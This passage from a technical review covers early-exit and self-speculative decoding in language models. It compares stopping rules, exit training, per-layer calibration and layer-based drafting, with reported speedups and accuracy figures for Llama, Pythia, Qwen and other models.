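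On another prompt, a threshold of 0.8 cut generation time from 1.42 to 1.17 seconds without changing the text. A threshold of 0.4 cut it to 0.89 seconds, but changed the year given in the text for John McCarthy coining a term from 1956 to 1965. Across six question-answering and summarization tasks, Chen and colleagues often found at least twofold speedups with similar scores.

Lioubashevski and colleagues tried to predict directly whether the top token had settled. Their rule exits at the first layer that their classifier assigns to the stage after the top token's saturation. They compared it with two of CALM's signals on next-word prediction in GPT-2 XL, an ordinary model with no exit training, and reported the highest accuracy each rule reached:

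| Rule | Accuracy | Speedup, counted in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax margin | 35.9% | 1.126× |
| State similarity | 37.5% | 1.003× |
| Settled-token classifier | 40.0% | 1.185× |

The classifier did best on both measures but skipped only about 16% of the layers. The state-similarity rule ran 99.7% of the layers, so its accuracy should be close to the full model's. It is odd that the classifier, which was meant to reproduce the full model's answers, did better, and this makes the comparison less clear. Lioubashevski and colleagues also ran the skipped layers as usual to fill the cache, so the speedups are hypothetical.

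### Ordinary models and models trained to exit

A high probability at an intermediate layer is a weaker reason to stop in an ordinary model than in EE-LLM, because the ordinary model's intermediate readings can be overconfident and later layers may still change the prediction. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 1 7B as it completed a Python function. For one token, the prediction was "range" from layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". Stopping at layer 24 would therefore have given a wrong token, even though stopping at layer 10 would have given the right one. Tokens in this example needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule could have saved only about 26% of the computation.

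Even when the top token is right, an early exit can distort the probabilities of the alternatives, which matters if the program samples.

Elhoushi and colleagues therefore continued training existing models with two changes. They skipped layers at random, skipping later layers more often, and they added a loss at intermediate layers, using the model's own output head at each one. The table compares readings at layer 16 of 32 with the final output. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and the other scores are percentages.

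| Model and test | Layer 16, ordinary | Layer 16, exit-trained | Final, ordinary | Final, exit-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, perplexity | 1,900 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.6 | 11.8 | 58.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, perplexity | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 27.6 | 38.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.0 | 14.8 | 65.5 | 62.5 |

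A perplexity of 110,000 is close to that of guessing uniformly among the about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Exit training greatly improved the middle layer, but stopping there for every token would still make most TriviaQA answers wrong. Exit training also lowered some final scores, and Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell by six points.

### Calibrating each exit

The same probability can correspond to different rates of agreement with the full model at different layers. Suppose predictions with a probability of 0.8 match the full model's prediction 70% of the time at layer 6 and 95% at layer 18. A single threshold of 0.8 would then be too loose at layer 6 or needlessly strict at layer 18.

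*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding* (Valade, 2024) gives each exit its own confidence threshold. Valade added four output heads to Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving the original weights unchanged. The user chooses a level of agreement with the full model, such as 90%. For each head, calibration finds the lowest confidence threshold above which at least that share of top tokens match the full model's. In all six models, entropy separated matching from non-matching predictions better than top probability or the margin did. Heads trained from random weights to match the full model's distribution indicated their uncertainty better than heads that started as copies of the final output head, which were often confident when wrong.

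In Pythia-2.8B, a target of 90% gave a 12% speedup, estimated from the average exit layer, and lowered PIQA accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. A target of 50% gave a 59% speedup and lowered accuracy to 61.5%.

These thresholds control agreement on single tokens, which is much weaker than a guarantee about the whole text, because small risks of error add up over many tokens. The method also calibrates every head on all tokens, but in use a deeper head receives only the tokens that did not exit at an earlier head. Those tokens are probably harder, so agreement at the deeper exits could fall below the target. Calibrating the heads in order, each on the tokens that reach it, would fix this.

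### Do newer models still gain?

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models with an oracle that exits at the first layer where the cosine similarity between that layer's logits and the final logits reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five points. They used 100 prompts per task. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the similarity of each layer's output to the final output with the number of layers that exiting there would skip.

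| Model | MMLU: layers skipped | GSM8K: layers skipped | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer less room for early exit. The Llama models fit this, but Qwen3 scores higher than Qwen2, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, scores highest. They also describe mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token, as less suitable for early exit than dense models, even though GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model.

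They treat the oracle's savings as an upper bound, but this is wrong because the oracle requires the whole logit vector to resemble the final one, which is much stricter than requiring the same top token. An oracle that checks only the top token, like Schuster and colleagues', would leave the text unchanged in this test and could exit earlier. The 26% that Elhoushi and colleagues calculated for one prompt on Llama 1 suggests how large the difference could be. Running the top-token oracle on the newer models would give a proper bound.

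More training probably makes early exit harder. In Pythia-12B, Wei and colleagues found that the middle layers' outputs became less like the final output as pretraining went on. Elhoushi and colleagues link Llama 3's much higher middle-layer perplexity to its training on more text. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also approached its final logits in later layers than the base version did.

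### Drafting with early layers

A program can use an early layer to draft several tokens and have the full model check them together, instead of accepting the early layer's predictions unchecked. This is a form of speculative decoding, which usually drafts with a separate small model. Checking tokens together saves time because a graphics processor can check several in one pass almost as fast as it can generate one.

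*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard rule for checking. If the draft gives a token probability $d$ and the full model gives it $p$, the program accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{d}\right)$$

After rejecting a draft token, the program samples a replacement from the tokens that the full model considers more probable than the draft does, with probability proportional to the difference. Suppose the draft gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the full model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program accepts a drafted A three quarters of the time, so A appears with probability 0.6. It always accepts a drafted B and replaces every rejected A with B, which brings B to 0.4. The output follows the full model's distribution exactly, however bad the draft is. Overconfidence in an early layer therefore slows generation but no longer changes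 the distribution of the text.

LayerSkip drafts tokens with the model's first layers, then checks them by running only the remaining layers, which also computes the states that drafting skipped. Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times on summarization, coding and other tasks when the model always picks the most probable token. The output matches what the same model, trained for early exit, would produce without drafting, but for Llama 3 8B that model is somewhat worse than the original.

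Drafting speeds up generation only if enough of the drafted tokens pass the check. Suppose a 32-layer model drafts eight tokens with its first 10 layers. Drafting takes 80 layer steps and checking takes another 22, for a total of about 3.2 ordinary passes. If all eight tokens are right, generation is 2.5 times as fast. If only two are right, the model produces three tokens, including the correction, slightly more slowly than it would without drafting.

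*SpecBound* uses confidence to avoid such losses. It stops drafting when a token's probability, after a layer-dependent temperature correction, hasn't reached 0.55 by layer 10, or when the draft is eight tokens long. The original weights stay frozen, but each intermediate layer needs a trained output head. On Vicuna and CodeLlama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the method was 1.93 to 2.33 times as fast as ordinary generation. For Vicuna-7B, the speedup fell from 2.15 to 1.88 times when tokens were sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the top token. Removing the depth limit reduced speed more than removing the length limit or the temperature correction.

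Valade used his calibrated exits in the same way. On Pythia-2.8B, the full model accepted 88.8% of the drafted tokens, compared with at most 53.6% when the exit layer and draft length were fixed as in LayerSkip. Higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean faster generation, because a cautious exit rule can raise acceptance by limiting drafts to easy tokens and leaving the rest to the full model.

Recent methods differ in how they use the early layers. *ECHO* (2026) divides the methods into those that add new modules for drafting and those that fine-tune the original output head to read early states. *HiSpec* (2025) adds a check in the middle of the model to reject bad drafts before the last layers run, and the final layer still checks everything that passes. In *Mirror Speculative Decoding* (2025), an early layer sends its most likely tokens to a separate draft model, which prepares continuations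 for each while the main model finishes its pass.

Using early layers to draft tokens is more promising than stopping computation at them, but the speedups above come mostly from Llama 2 and other models of its generation. Newer models may need more exit training to draft equally well because their middle layers are harder to decode. Running SpecBound on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the same training for the added heads, would show how much of the speedup remains on the newer model.
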